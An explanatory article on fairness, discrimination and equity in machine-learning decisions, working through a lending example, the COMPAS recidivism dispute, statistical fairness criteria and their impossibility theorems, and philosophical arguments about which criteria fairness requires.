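# Fairness, discrimination and equity in machine learning: how political values and algorithms shape each other

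## What these systems decide and what the three words mean

Algorithmic fairness studies whether computer models treat people justly when organisations use them to make decisions. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to choose whom to interview. American courts consult a score called COMPAS, the subject of a famous dispute in 2016, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (Naudts and Vedder, 2025) recounts how Dutch officials checked childcare benefit claims with risk-scoring algorithms that rested on the prejudice that ethnic minorities and poor people were more likely to commit fraud. In June 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026)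 reported on a job applicant who says that a screening tool made by the software firm Workday shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him.

People who object to such decisions mostly describe the problem as one of fairness, discrimination or equity. Political theorists, judges and voters disagree about what each word means. Before a model can apply any of the three concepts, somebody has to choose one definition and write it as a rule or a number.

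### From past cases to a decision

*Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes how institutions, since long before computers, have represented a population as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement. They look for patterns in the table and assume that the next person will follow them. The book calls this assumption a "leap of faith".

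A lender that wants to predict whether applicants will repay their loans can start with a table of past borrowers, one per row. Most of the columns hold features, which are facts the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. Another column holds the target variable, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A row with both features and outcome is a training example. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that takes only the features and comes close to the recorded outcomes. The lender then applies that formula to new applicants.

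The book's chapter *Classification* puts this in symbols. Write X for the features and Y for the target, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repays and Y = 0 for one who does not. The ideal formula is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with features x who repay. Its value for a given person is that person's score. No lender can find r(x) by counting, because the number of possible combinations of features grows exponentially with the number of columns, and most combinations turn up once or never. Learning algorithms approximate it.

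Someone must set a threshold to turn scores into decisions. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default. Lending to a person with score r brings in $1,000r on average and loses $3,000(1 − r). These amounts are equal at r = 0.75, so a lender maximizing profit approves everyone who scores above 0.75. If a default cost only $1,000, the threshold would be 0.5. The lender cannot get the threshold from the data, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the lender, or for anyone else the lender chooses to consider.

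Scores need not come from machine learning. Body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is a score, and a clinic applies a threshold to it when it treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so the clinic will make more mistakes for some groups than for others, even though nobody intended that.

Mistakes come in two kinds. In lending, call a prediction "positive" when the model predicts repayment. A false positive is then an applicant who looks safe and would default, and a false negative is one who looks risky and would have repaid. "Positive" here does not mean welcome: in a model of reoffending, the positive prediction is the one that may keep a person in jail. Two rates summarise how often a model gets things right and wrong:

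- The true positive rate is the share predicted to repay among all the people who would in fact repay.
- The false positive rate is the share predicted to repay among all the people who would not.

Both rates are calculated over people grouped by what they would actually do, and this is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, otherwise a good guide to the debate, divides the false positives by everyone predicted to have the trait, which gives a different quantity.

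The last term is the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome. The base rate can make accuracy misleading. Fatal road accidents are so rare that a useless model that predicts "no fatal accident" for every driver will almost always be right.

All this depends on the table being a reasonably accurate record of the world, which it often isn't. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that data can pass on the prejudices of earlier decision makers. If past managers promoted mostly men, a model that learns to pick out "people like those we promoted" will learn the managers' preferences along with any skill they had in spotting talent.

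Deleting the column for sex or race is a poor remedy, because other columns act as proxies, neutral traits that stand in for the deleted one, as a postcode may for race. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing were slightly correlated with being a woman in the United States. One such clue reveals little about a person's sex, but a whole browsing history contains hundreds, which together can identify it fairly well. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found the effect in 20,000 real applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A simple statistical model without access to the sensitive traits still gave favourable decisions to a marginalised ethnic and socio-economic group at 0.67 times the comparison group's rate. A neural network, which is more flexible, told good borrowers from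 bad ones more accurately, but the ratio fell to 0.58.

### A lending example

In a smaller, fictitious case, 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to lenders who use the same model. The model gives each applicant a high or low score, and the lenders approve the high scorers.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 600 | 480 | 120 | Approve |
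| A | Low | 400 | 80 | 320 | Refuse |
| B | High | 200 | 160 | 40 | Approve |
| B | Low | 800 | 160 | 640 | Refuse |

In group A, 560 people would repay (a base rate of 56%), compared with 320 in group B (32%). The table doesn't show why the groups differ. The cause might be wages, inherited wealth, past exclusion from credit or something else. The table also includes information that real lenders lack, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

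### Fairness, discrimination, equity

Fairness means giving people what they are due. The phrase comes from a Roman definition of justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* quotes from the sixth-century *Institutes* of Justinian. The definition deliberately leaves open what someone is due. That could depend on merit, need, a promise, or an equal share, and most disputes about fairness are about which of these should apply.

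Discrimination is narrower. It means treating people worse because of a group they belong to, or putting a group at a disadvantage through a neutral rule without good reason. British lawyers call the first direct discrimination and the second indirect discrimination; the American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer who picks a man over an equally qualified woman because he is a man discriminates directly. An employer who demands a minimum height that the work does not require discriminates indirectly, because the rule shuts out more women than men. The law covers only protected characteristics, which in the United States include race, sex, religion and disability. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, notes that a firm which turns away smokers because they are on average less productive may be wronging them, but this does not obviously seem like discrimination.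 The two prohibitions can conflict, since an employer may have to look at race to notice that a neutral rule is hurting one racial group. Minow (2023), in *Equality, Equity, and Algorithms*, argues that predictive software makes this tension worse.

Equity means adjusting treatment or shares to people's differing circumstances, rather than giving everyone the same. *Equality vs. Equity* (Minow, 2021) describes a well-known cartoon that illustrates the idea. Three children of different heights try to watch a ball game over a fence. Under "Equality", each stands on one box, and the smallest can't see the game. Under "Equity", the tallest gives up a box, the smallest stands on two, and all three can see.

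The cartoon does not clearly separate equality from equity. Harry Brighouse, a philosopher of education, objected in Crooked Timber's *Conceptions of Equity in Education* (2022) that both pictures show equality, one of boxes and the other of views. *Conceptions of Educational Equity* (Levinson, Geron and Brighouse, 2022) identifies at least five ways educators use the word "equity". It can mean equal outcomes for every child, the same spread of outcomes in every population, or equal resources, and the last of these is close to what the cartoon labels "Equality". Minow worries instead that the two words have become weapons. President Biden put "equity" into executive orders on his first day in office, critics took this as a plan to favour some races over others, and the dispute obscured decades of American law that had pursued tailored treatment in the name of equality.

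A round of hiring shows how the three values differ. A firm gives every applicant a 40-minute online test and interviews those who score above 70.

A server fault deletes half of a man's test answers, and the firm will not let him retake the test. This is unfair because he was owed a mark for the work he did. It is not discrimination, because the fault was random and nobody treated him worse for belonging to a group. It is not a question of equity either, because nothing in his circumstances calls for an adjustment.

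A blind applicant needs longer for each question because she uses a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud. The firm gives her the same 40 minutes as everyone else. This rule does not single her out, but it puts blind applicants at a disadvantage, and the firm will struggle to justify it if the job does not require speed. Her complaint is one of indirect discrimination, and the remedy, extra time, is equity. Minow points out that the law already requires such individual accommodations for students with disabilities, under the name of antidiscrimination, inclusion or equality.

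Another applicant grew up in a home without a computer and types slowly. By the same reasoning, giving him extra time would also be equity. Refusing it would be hard to call discrimination, because poverty is not among the protected categories that *Classification* names for the United States. People who think jobs should not depend on what one's parents could afford will call the refusal unfair, while those who think a test should measure what people can do today will not. If the firm does give him ten extra minutes and he beats a rival to the interview by two points, the rival may well call the extra time unfair.

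### One concept, rival conceptions

These people share the idea that applicants should get what they are due, but they disagree about what that is. Philosophers call the shared idea a concept and each worked-out version of it a conception. Naudts and Vedder take a similar distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom justice has a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", and a varying part, the criterion that settles which cases are alike. Two lenders can both accept the constant part but judge the same model differently because one counts applicants as alike when they have the same score and the other counts them as alike when they would in fact repay.

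In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie offered an explanation of why nobody wins such arguments. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin. The title belongs to whichever team plays the game best, and every team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. They can give reasons and win converts, but there is no general principle for weighing speed against direction.

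Gallie argued that some real concepts work like "the champions" in this game. They express approval of an achievement that has several parts, which people can rank in different orders, and its standards change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party also knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends that use against theirs. Gallie called these concepts essentially contested, meaning that using them properly involves endless disputes about their proper use, which respectable arguments sustain but never settle. Social justice was one of his examples. He found two versions of it in everyday use, one in which people should receive what they merit and another in which everyone who co-operates should get the means to a decent life.

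One objection is that the supporters may be confused, because there may be no single title to compete for, only fast bowling and straight bowling, each good in its way. Gallie replied that the teams compete for one title if they all learned the game from a common model, an "exemplar", whose play they all accept as the way to play. He also required it to be plausible that the rivalry keeps the game healthy.

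Fairness in machine learning fits Gallie's description of the dispute. Naudts and Vedder call fairness, justice and equality essentially contested, and cite a survey of AI policy documents for the Council of Europe in which justice and fairness varied less across countries and cultures than any other principle. That agreement lasts only until someone asks what the words require. It is less clear that there is a common exemplar. Binns thinks that "fairness", as computer scientists use it, is a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian ideas, which sounds closer to the objection than to Gallie's reply. One could point to the long history of protest against slavery, caste and segregation as the shared model, but the fit is loose, as Gallie admitted it was for his own examples. Even if the dispute never ends, the lender's software will apply some conception of fairness from the first day it runs.

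### Worse than others, or worse than I am owed

Complaints of unfairness can also be comparative or non-comparative. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, separated cases in which a person's due depends on how others fare from cases in which it does not. If John is sharing a pie, his fair share depends on who else has a claim to it. If someone has already promised him the whole pie, what the others get doesn't affect what he is due. People make a comparative complaint when they object to being treated worse than others, and a non-comparative one when they object to being treated worse than they were owed. A non-comparative complaint would stand even if the person making it were the only applicant.

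Some scholars use "fairness" only for complaints about how a person is treated compared with others, and "justice" for the rest. The choice of label matters little as long as both kinds of complaint are considered. If a bank refuses an applicant because it read the wrong person's credit file, the applicant has a serious grievance, even if the bank was equally careless with everyone.

The two kinds of complaint can call for opposite remedies. *Distributive Justice* describes a comparative standard that requires everyone to receive the same proportion of what they deserve, so a world in which everyone gets 10% meets it. Binns gives an example closer to real software. Suppose men reoffend more often than women, and a prison service requires its risk model to keep men and women in prison at the same rate. Some women will then stay in prison longer although they are less likely to reoffend. Each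 of them can object that her own risk did not justify the extra months, even though the rates for the two groups are equal.

In the lending example, refusing all 2,000 applicants would remove every comparative complaint, because no one would fare worse than anyone else. But 880 people who would have repaid would go without a loan. Whether a lender owes a loan to everyone who would repay it is a separate question, and a bank's shareholders and applicants are unlikely to agree on it.

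## Statistical criteria of fairness and why they conflict

### The COMPAS dispute

In Broward County, Florida, courts used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The software turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10, and race is not one of the inputs. Northpointe, the company that developed it, labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

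In 2016, ProPublica's news investigation *Machine Bias* reported large racial disparities in the scores. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted every score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

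| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of higher-risk predictions that were correct | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

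Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion. The company based its case on the last row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score was right about equally often for both races, so a judge learns about as much from such a score whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants, particularly those the tool wrongly marked as future criminals.

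ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same mistakes by different totals. ProPublica's false positive rate divides them by the number of defendants who had no new arrest. Dividing them by the number of defendants with a higher-risk prediction instead gives 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which reverses the disparity ProPublica found. These percentages are 100% minus those in the last row of the table, which was Northpointe's evidence.

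*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building ProPublica's two-year dataset had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and the last row are therefore too high. The error rates barely change when the mistake is corrected, because each covers only people who reoffended or only people who did not, so it doesn't depend on the relative size of the two groups.

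### Four criteria for comparing groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria of fairness, but most of the debate is about four of them. The lending example from the previous section contains enough information to compute all four. In that example, the lender approves everyone with a high score.

- Statistical parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, so that P(approve | A) = P(approve | B). The lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A (60%) and 200 of 1,000 in group B (20%).
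- Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in both groups. Of those who would repay, the lender approves 480 of 560 in A (85.7%) and 160 of 320 in B (50%). Of those who would not, it approves 120 of 440 in A (27.3%) and 40 of 680 in B (5.9%).
- Predictive parity holds when the same share of positive predictions is correct in each group. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is 480 of 600 in A and 160 of 200 in B, which is 80% in both.
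- Calibration within groups holds when, in each group, P(repay | score = s) = s for every score s. If "high" stands for a score of 80% and "low" for 20%, the model satisfies it exactly, since 80 of A's 400 low scorers and 160 of B's 800 would repay.

So the model satisfies predictive parity and calibration, as COMPAS roughly did, but fails statistical parity and equalized odds. Half of B's creditworthy applicants do not get a loan, compared with one in seven of A's.

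Predictive parity and calibration coincide here only because there are two scores. With a finer scale, approved applicants in one group might mostly score 95% and those in the other mostly 76%. Even if every score were accurate, approved applicants in the first group would repay more often, which would violate predictive parity.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) saw two flaws in statistical parity and proposed equalized odds to replace it. A lender can satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the approval rates match. Statistical parity also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ, because a lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 56% of A and 32% of B. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro also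 proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives an argument for calibration based on incentives. If a score of 80% meant a 90% chance of repayment in one group and 70% in the other, a lender who could see group membership would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. The paper also gives an equally natural argument for balanced errors, that two people who go on to behave alike should not get systematically different scores because of their group.

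### Similar people, similar chances

All four criteria compare groups, and a lender can satisfy any of them while treating some individual outrageously. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a criterion for individuals instead, that similar people should get similar outcomes. They suppose that someone has set a distance d(x, y) between every two people x and y, with 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to the decision. The model, M, gives each person a probability of each outcome. It is fair if, for every pair,

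D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, one of their choices for D is simply the difference between the two chances of a yes. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may not have approval chances more than ten percentage points apart.

Suppose the distance between two borrowers is the difference between their scores, so high and low scorers are 0.6 apart. The lender's rule breaks the condition because it always approves high scorers and never approves low scorers, a difference of 1 in approval probability. On a finer scale, any sharp cutoff would break it, because people just above and just below the line are nearly identical. The lender has to use a lottery instead. For instance, it could approve high scorers with probability 0.8 and low scorers with probability 0.2, so it would approve 56% of A and 32% of B.

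That 24-point gap is also the largest that the condition allows with this distance. Making A's spread of scores match B's requires moving 40% of A's members a distance of 0.6, which is an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 per member. This average is called the earthmover distance, and Dwork and her co-authors proved that their condition guarantees approximate statistical parity only when it is small.

The definition's requirements depend on d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose d or a civil rights organisation to propose it, in public, and they admit that justifying it is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. Although the definition is precise, people who disagree about fairness will disagree about d. Dwork and colleagues mention that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts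 to changing who counts as similar to whom. Someone who thinks B's low scores reflect past exclusion from credit will want to do the same for borrowers.

### Why the group criteria conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that it was arithmetically impossible for Northpointe to have equalized the error rates while keeping its predictive parity.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. Np of them would repay, and the lender approves Np × TPR of these, where TPR is the true positive rate. They make up a share PPV of everyone it approves, so for each correct approval there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying gives the number of mistaken approvals, and dividing that by the N(1 − p) people who would not repay gives the false positive rate:

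FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

For group A this is (0.56/0.44) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.857 = 0.273, and for group B it is (0.32/0.68) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.5 = 0.059. Both match the rates counted from the table.

Now suppose the lender insists on the same PPV and the same true positive rate in both groups. The last two factors are then equal, but the first is 1.27 in A and 0.47 in B, so A's false positive rate must be 2.7 times B's. This holds for any method of prediction. The lender escapes only if the base rates are equal or if it never approves anyone who would default, in which case both false positive rates are zero. (A lender who approves nobody also escapes, trivially.)

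For COMPAS, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants in ProPublica's data. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 1.6 times as high. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white reoffenders). Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable, but not this particular one. Raising the cutoff to the level some of ProPublica's critics preferred would not have removed it, since Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates there too.

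She also calculated how the gap could affect sentences. Suppose judges add ten months to the sentence of everyone above the cutoff. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average sentences of black and white defendants would then differ by ten months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, black defendants in this group would serve about two months more than white defendants.

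The lender can choose which criterion to satisfy, but each choice has a drawback. The table compares its present rule with two others. The lender could equalise approval rates by approving 400 people in each group, made up of 400 high scorers in A, and all 200 high scorers plus 200 low scorers in B. It could equalise the odds by using the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts the decisions separately for each group, with lotteries where necessary. It would then approve a random 66% of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers and a random 13% of B's low scorers.

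| Rule | Approved (A / B) | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve high scorers | 60% / 20% | 85.7% / 50% | 27.3% / 5.9% | 80% / 80% |
| Equal approval rates | 40% / 40% | 57.1% / 62.5% | 18.2% / 29.4% | 80% / 50% |
| Equalized odds | 39.5% / 30.3% | 56.4% / 56.4% | 17.9% / 17.9% | 80% / 59.7% |

Equalized odds means refusing about 205 high scorers in A and lending to about 103 low scorers in B, most of whom will default. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default costs $1,000, the lender's profit falls from $480,000 to about $295,000. If each default costs $3,000, as in the previous section, the lender loses about $107,000 and would do better to lend to nobody, which equalises the rates by levelling down. Hardt and his co-authors see it as an advantage that the decision maker bears the cost of poor prediction, because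 this gives it a reason to collect better data. That works if better data exist and the lender can survive the losses until it finds them.

### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about three conditions on the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires people who have the outcome to receive the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who do not have it. In the lending example, repayers' scores average 71% in A and 50% in B, while the scores of those who would default average 36% and 24%, so both kinds of balance fail.

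The proof needs little more than school algebra. Let x be the average score of people who would not repay and y the average score of those who would. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate, because a score of 80% goes to people of whom 80% repay, and so on down the scale. The group's average score is also (1 − p)x + py, so

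(1 − p)x + py = p.

For group A this is 0.44x + 0.56y = 0.56, and for group B it is 0.68x + 0.32y = 0.32. The two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone who would repay scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

That is the first exception, perfect prediction. The second is equal base rates, which make the two lines coincide, so many values of x and y satisfy both. A lender could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score would be useless for deciding whom to approve. Outside these two cases, no score meets all three conditions, whether it comes from software or from a loan officer's judgement.

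Calibrated scores also cannot satisfy statistical parity, which requires the same average score in both groups, because they average 56% in A and 32% in B. These results were not entirely new in 2016. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s and shown that they could not all be satisfied at once.

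Their own theorem is broader and shows that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. They treat a criterion as a comparison between the groups' averages of some quantity. If the groups' data differ at all, then even when a model passes every comparison on the list, the averages of some other quantity will differ. This is true even when base rates are equal. But under the proof's definition, any statistical difference is a violation, including one that may not matter to anyone, such as a difference in the average age of applicants. The theorem is therefore a better reason to distrust a certificate of fairness than to think that every model is unfair.

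### Ways round the result

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few regulators or firms would demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV when each may differ a little between groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found plenty as long as the base rates were less than about 20 points apart. Kleinberg and his co-authors had proved that even approximate fairness needs approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but the counts show that these conditions can be fairly loose.

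Bell and colleagues then looked at five real datasets. On a Ukrainian mathematics test, where the outcome had a base rate of 40% among rural pupils and 28% among urban ones, a school could select anything from 5% to 90% of pupils and stay within the tolerances. On the German test, with base rates of 27% and 9%, no selection did. However, the researchers used the true outcomes to search for a suitable set of people, so finding one proves that such a set exists but not that a model could find it in advance.

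Gaps measured in percentage points also shrink when a lender approves fewer people. Suppose the lender in the example approves only 180 of A's high scorers and 120 of B's, chosen by lot. PPV stays at 80% in both groups, the true positive rates are 25.7% for A and 30% for B, and the false positive rates are 8.2% and 3.5%. The groups now differ by less than five points on each measure. But the lender turns away 640 people who would have repaid, up from 240, and A's false positive rate is still more than double B's.

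Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness there is to share out. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they add up miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them, giving more weight to scores and outcomes where both groups are well represented, and prove that the total equals

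(mean squared error) × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

They call this total the unfairness budget. In the lending example it is 0.16 × (0.636 − 0.393) = 0.039, all of it imbalance, because the scores are calibrated in each group. A correction that doesn't change accuracy can only replace one form of unfairness with another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness software on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total. If the groups stay as they are, only more accurate prediction can reduce the total. With scores of 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%, the budget would fall by 44%.

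This helps correct the common belief that fairness requires giving up accuracy, but it has limits. Unfairness to A and unfairness to B cancel out in the total, so the total can be small even when both are large. The total also excludes statistical parity, which is how the neural network in Alcarva's banking data could be more accurate than the simpler model and still have a wider gap in favourable decisions. The tight link to accuracy holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. For a target such as the amount repaid, Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that is calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ.

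Another approach is to require the score to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that this is often possible with a single cutoff for everyone, and achieved it for COMPAS. In the lending example, it can be done by replacing each person's score with the repayment rate among people in their group who got the same decision under the equalized-odds rule from the table above. In A the new scores are 80% for the approved and 40% for the refused, and in B they are about 60% and 20%. All four scores are calibrated. A lender who breaks even at 50% and sees only these scores will approve exactly the people the rule approved.

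The lender loses information because A's new 40% score lumps low scorers together with high scorers who lost the lottery. A lender who still had the old scores would go back to them. PPV remains unequal, at 80% and 60%. The method also depends on the cutoff and the quality of the data. If a lender breaks even at 75%, the only scores that would work in this example would lead it to refuse everybody.

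All of these proposals take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them change, because people adjust their behaviour to how an institution will classify them. A tax authority whose software flags likely evaders, for instance, could first use lotteries to equalise the error rates between two groups. It could then change the stakes, such as by setting heavier fines for the group that evades more, until the same share of each group pays its taxes. Base rates would then be equal, and equalized odds and predictive parity could both hold.

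Penn and Patty acknowledge that, under their approach, the same flag may have worse consequences for members of one group than for members of the other. They note that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already work this way, and that in some circumstances the consequences can be equal as well. Their model also treats behaviour as a choice, which suits tax evasion better than lending, because a borrower who loses her job may be unable to repay whatever the incentive. Even for taxes, someone fined more than his neighbour for the same offence because of his group is unlikely to accept matching error rates as a justification.

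## Does fairness require any of these criteria?

If fairness required every criterion in the previous section, nearly all predictions about groups with different base rates would be unfair, and many scholars read the impossibility theorems that way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) suggests instead that the theorems mostly show conflicts between flawed criteria and set no deeper limit on fair prediction. The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the best-known argument for doubting the criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which holds that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

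### Coins in two rooms

Hedden imagines a set of coins with different biases, each labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. Everyone gets a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads for every score above 0.5.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

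| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
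| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row corresponds to a criterion that requires the two figures to match, and the predictor fails all ten. It satisfies calibration within groups, because a coin's label gives its true chance in either room. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair predictor satisfies it.
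2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor violates all ten criteria in the table.
4. So fairness requires none of the ten.

The violations arise because room A contains clearer cases and room B contains near toss-ups, so the predictor makes twice as many mistakes in B. Hedden argues that the predictor is nevertheless fair because it ignores the rooms, a coin's bias is obviously the right thing to look at, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. By "fair" he means that it isn't unfair to individuals because of their group membership. An interviewer who marks a candidate down for poor eye contact may be unfair in some other way if eye contact has nothing to do with the candidate's group.

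### Rooms and races

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects people's circumstances and behaviour. He replies, correctly, that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires. But fairness could still require a criterion for racial groups in an unjust society without requiring it in his coin example.

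Lazar and Stone (2023) make this argument in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They agree that nothing is unjust in the coin case, because the gap is an innocent statistical artefact, neither room has suffered injustice and nothing is at stake. They think the gap would start to seem more unfair if people played repeatedly for prizes and penalties, and that a history of oppression would make it worse. Random assignment can produce a gap this large between two rooms of 20 people, but would almost never do so between two rooms of 20,000. A large gap between races therefore needs another explanation, which may involve an injustice.

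Lazar and Stone propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They mention exam-invigilation software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Their condition does not require equal error rates. If "performance" means accuracy, the coin predictor would meet it even if everyone in room B were oppressed, since no more accurate predictor exists.

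Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, question whether it is always fair to treat people with the same risk alike. In their example, a mortgage lender accurately predicts that a single mother is a high credit risk. She has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable, reliable childcare. The lender treats her the same as another applicant who poses the same risk but has faced no such obstacle. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the two cases are not alike, because structural injustice helps explain the mother's risk. If so, even a lender using a perfectly calibrated score can treat people unfairly, and comparing error rates won't reveal it. They want human decision makers to take such histories into account and to gather more information when unsure.

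It is less clear what the lender should do about the mother's application. Her risk of default is real, and she could lose the house if she can't repay the loan. Her history might be a better argument for subsidised credit or public childcare than for a different score.

### A coin's chance and a person's

The coin predictor also has information that no lender or court has. Anyone can find a coin's bias by tossing it thousands of times, but a court cannot release the same defendant thousands of times and count the new offences. It has to rely on records of other people who resemble him.

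In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes a moral difference, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals and a prediction based on other people's records goes against it. Such a prediction may need to meet extra conditions to be fair, including on who suffers from its mistakes. They compare the two kinds of prediction to two types of whale. A healthy red whale of one type proves that whales in general don't need to be blue to be healthy, but whales of the other type might still need to be. Likewise, a fair prediction about coins doesn't prove that predictions from group data can be fair without equal error rates.

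This shows a gap in the argument, though it doesn't show that fairness requires any of the ten criteria. Hedden also gives a version of the case without coins, in which people scored by any calibrated predictor of ordinary behaviour, such as loan default, are sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between rooms, but the predictor is not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. Because these predictions can be based on other people's records, everyone in both rooms could complain of not being treated as an individual, and equal error rates would not answer that complaint.

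When a coin labelled 0.4 lands heads, the predictor hasn't overlooked anything about its owner, but a borrower who gets a low score and would have repaid may have careful habits or helpful relatives that the lender's data leave out. The philosopher David Grant, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, bases an objection on such cases. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have trouble distinguishing themselves from those who would not. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness and defends a revised version of equalized odds.

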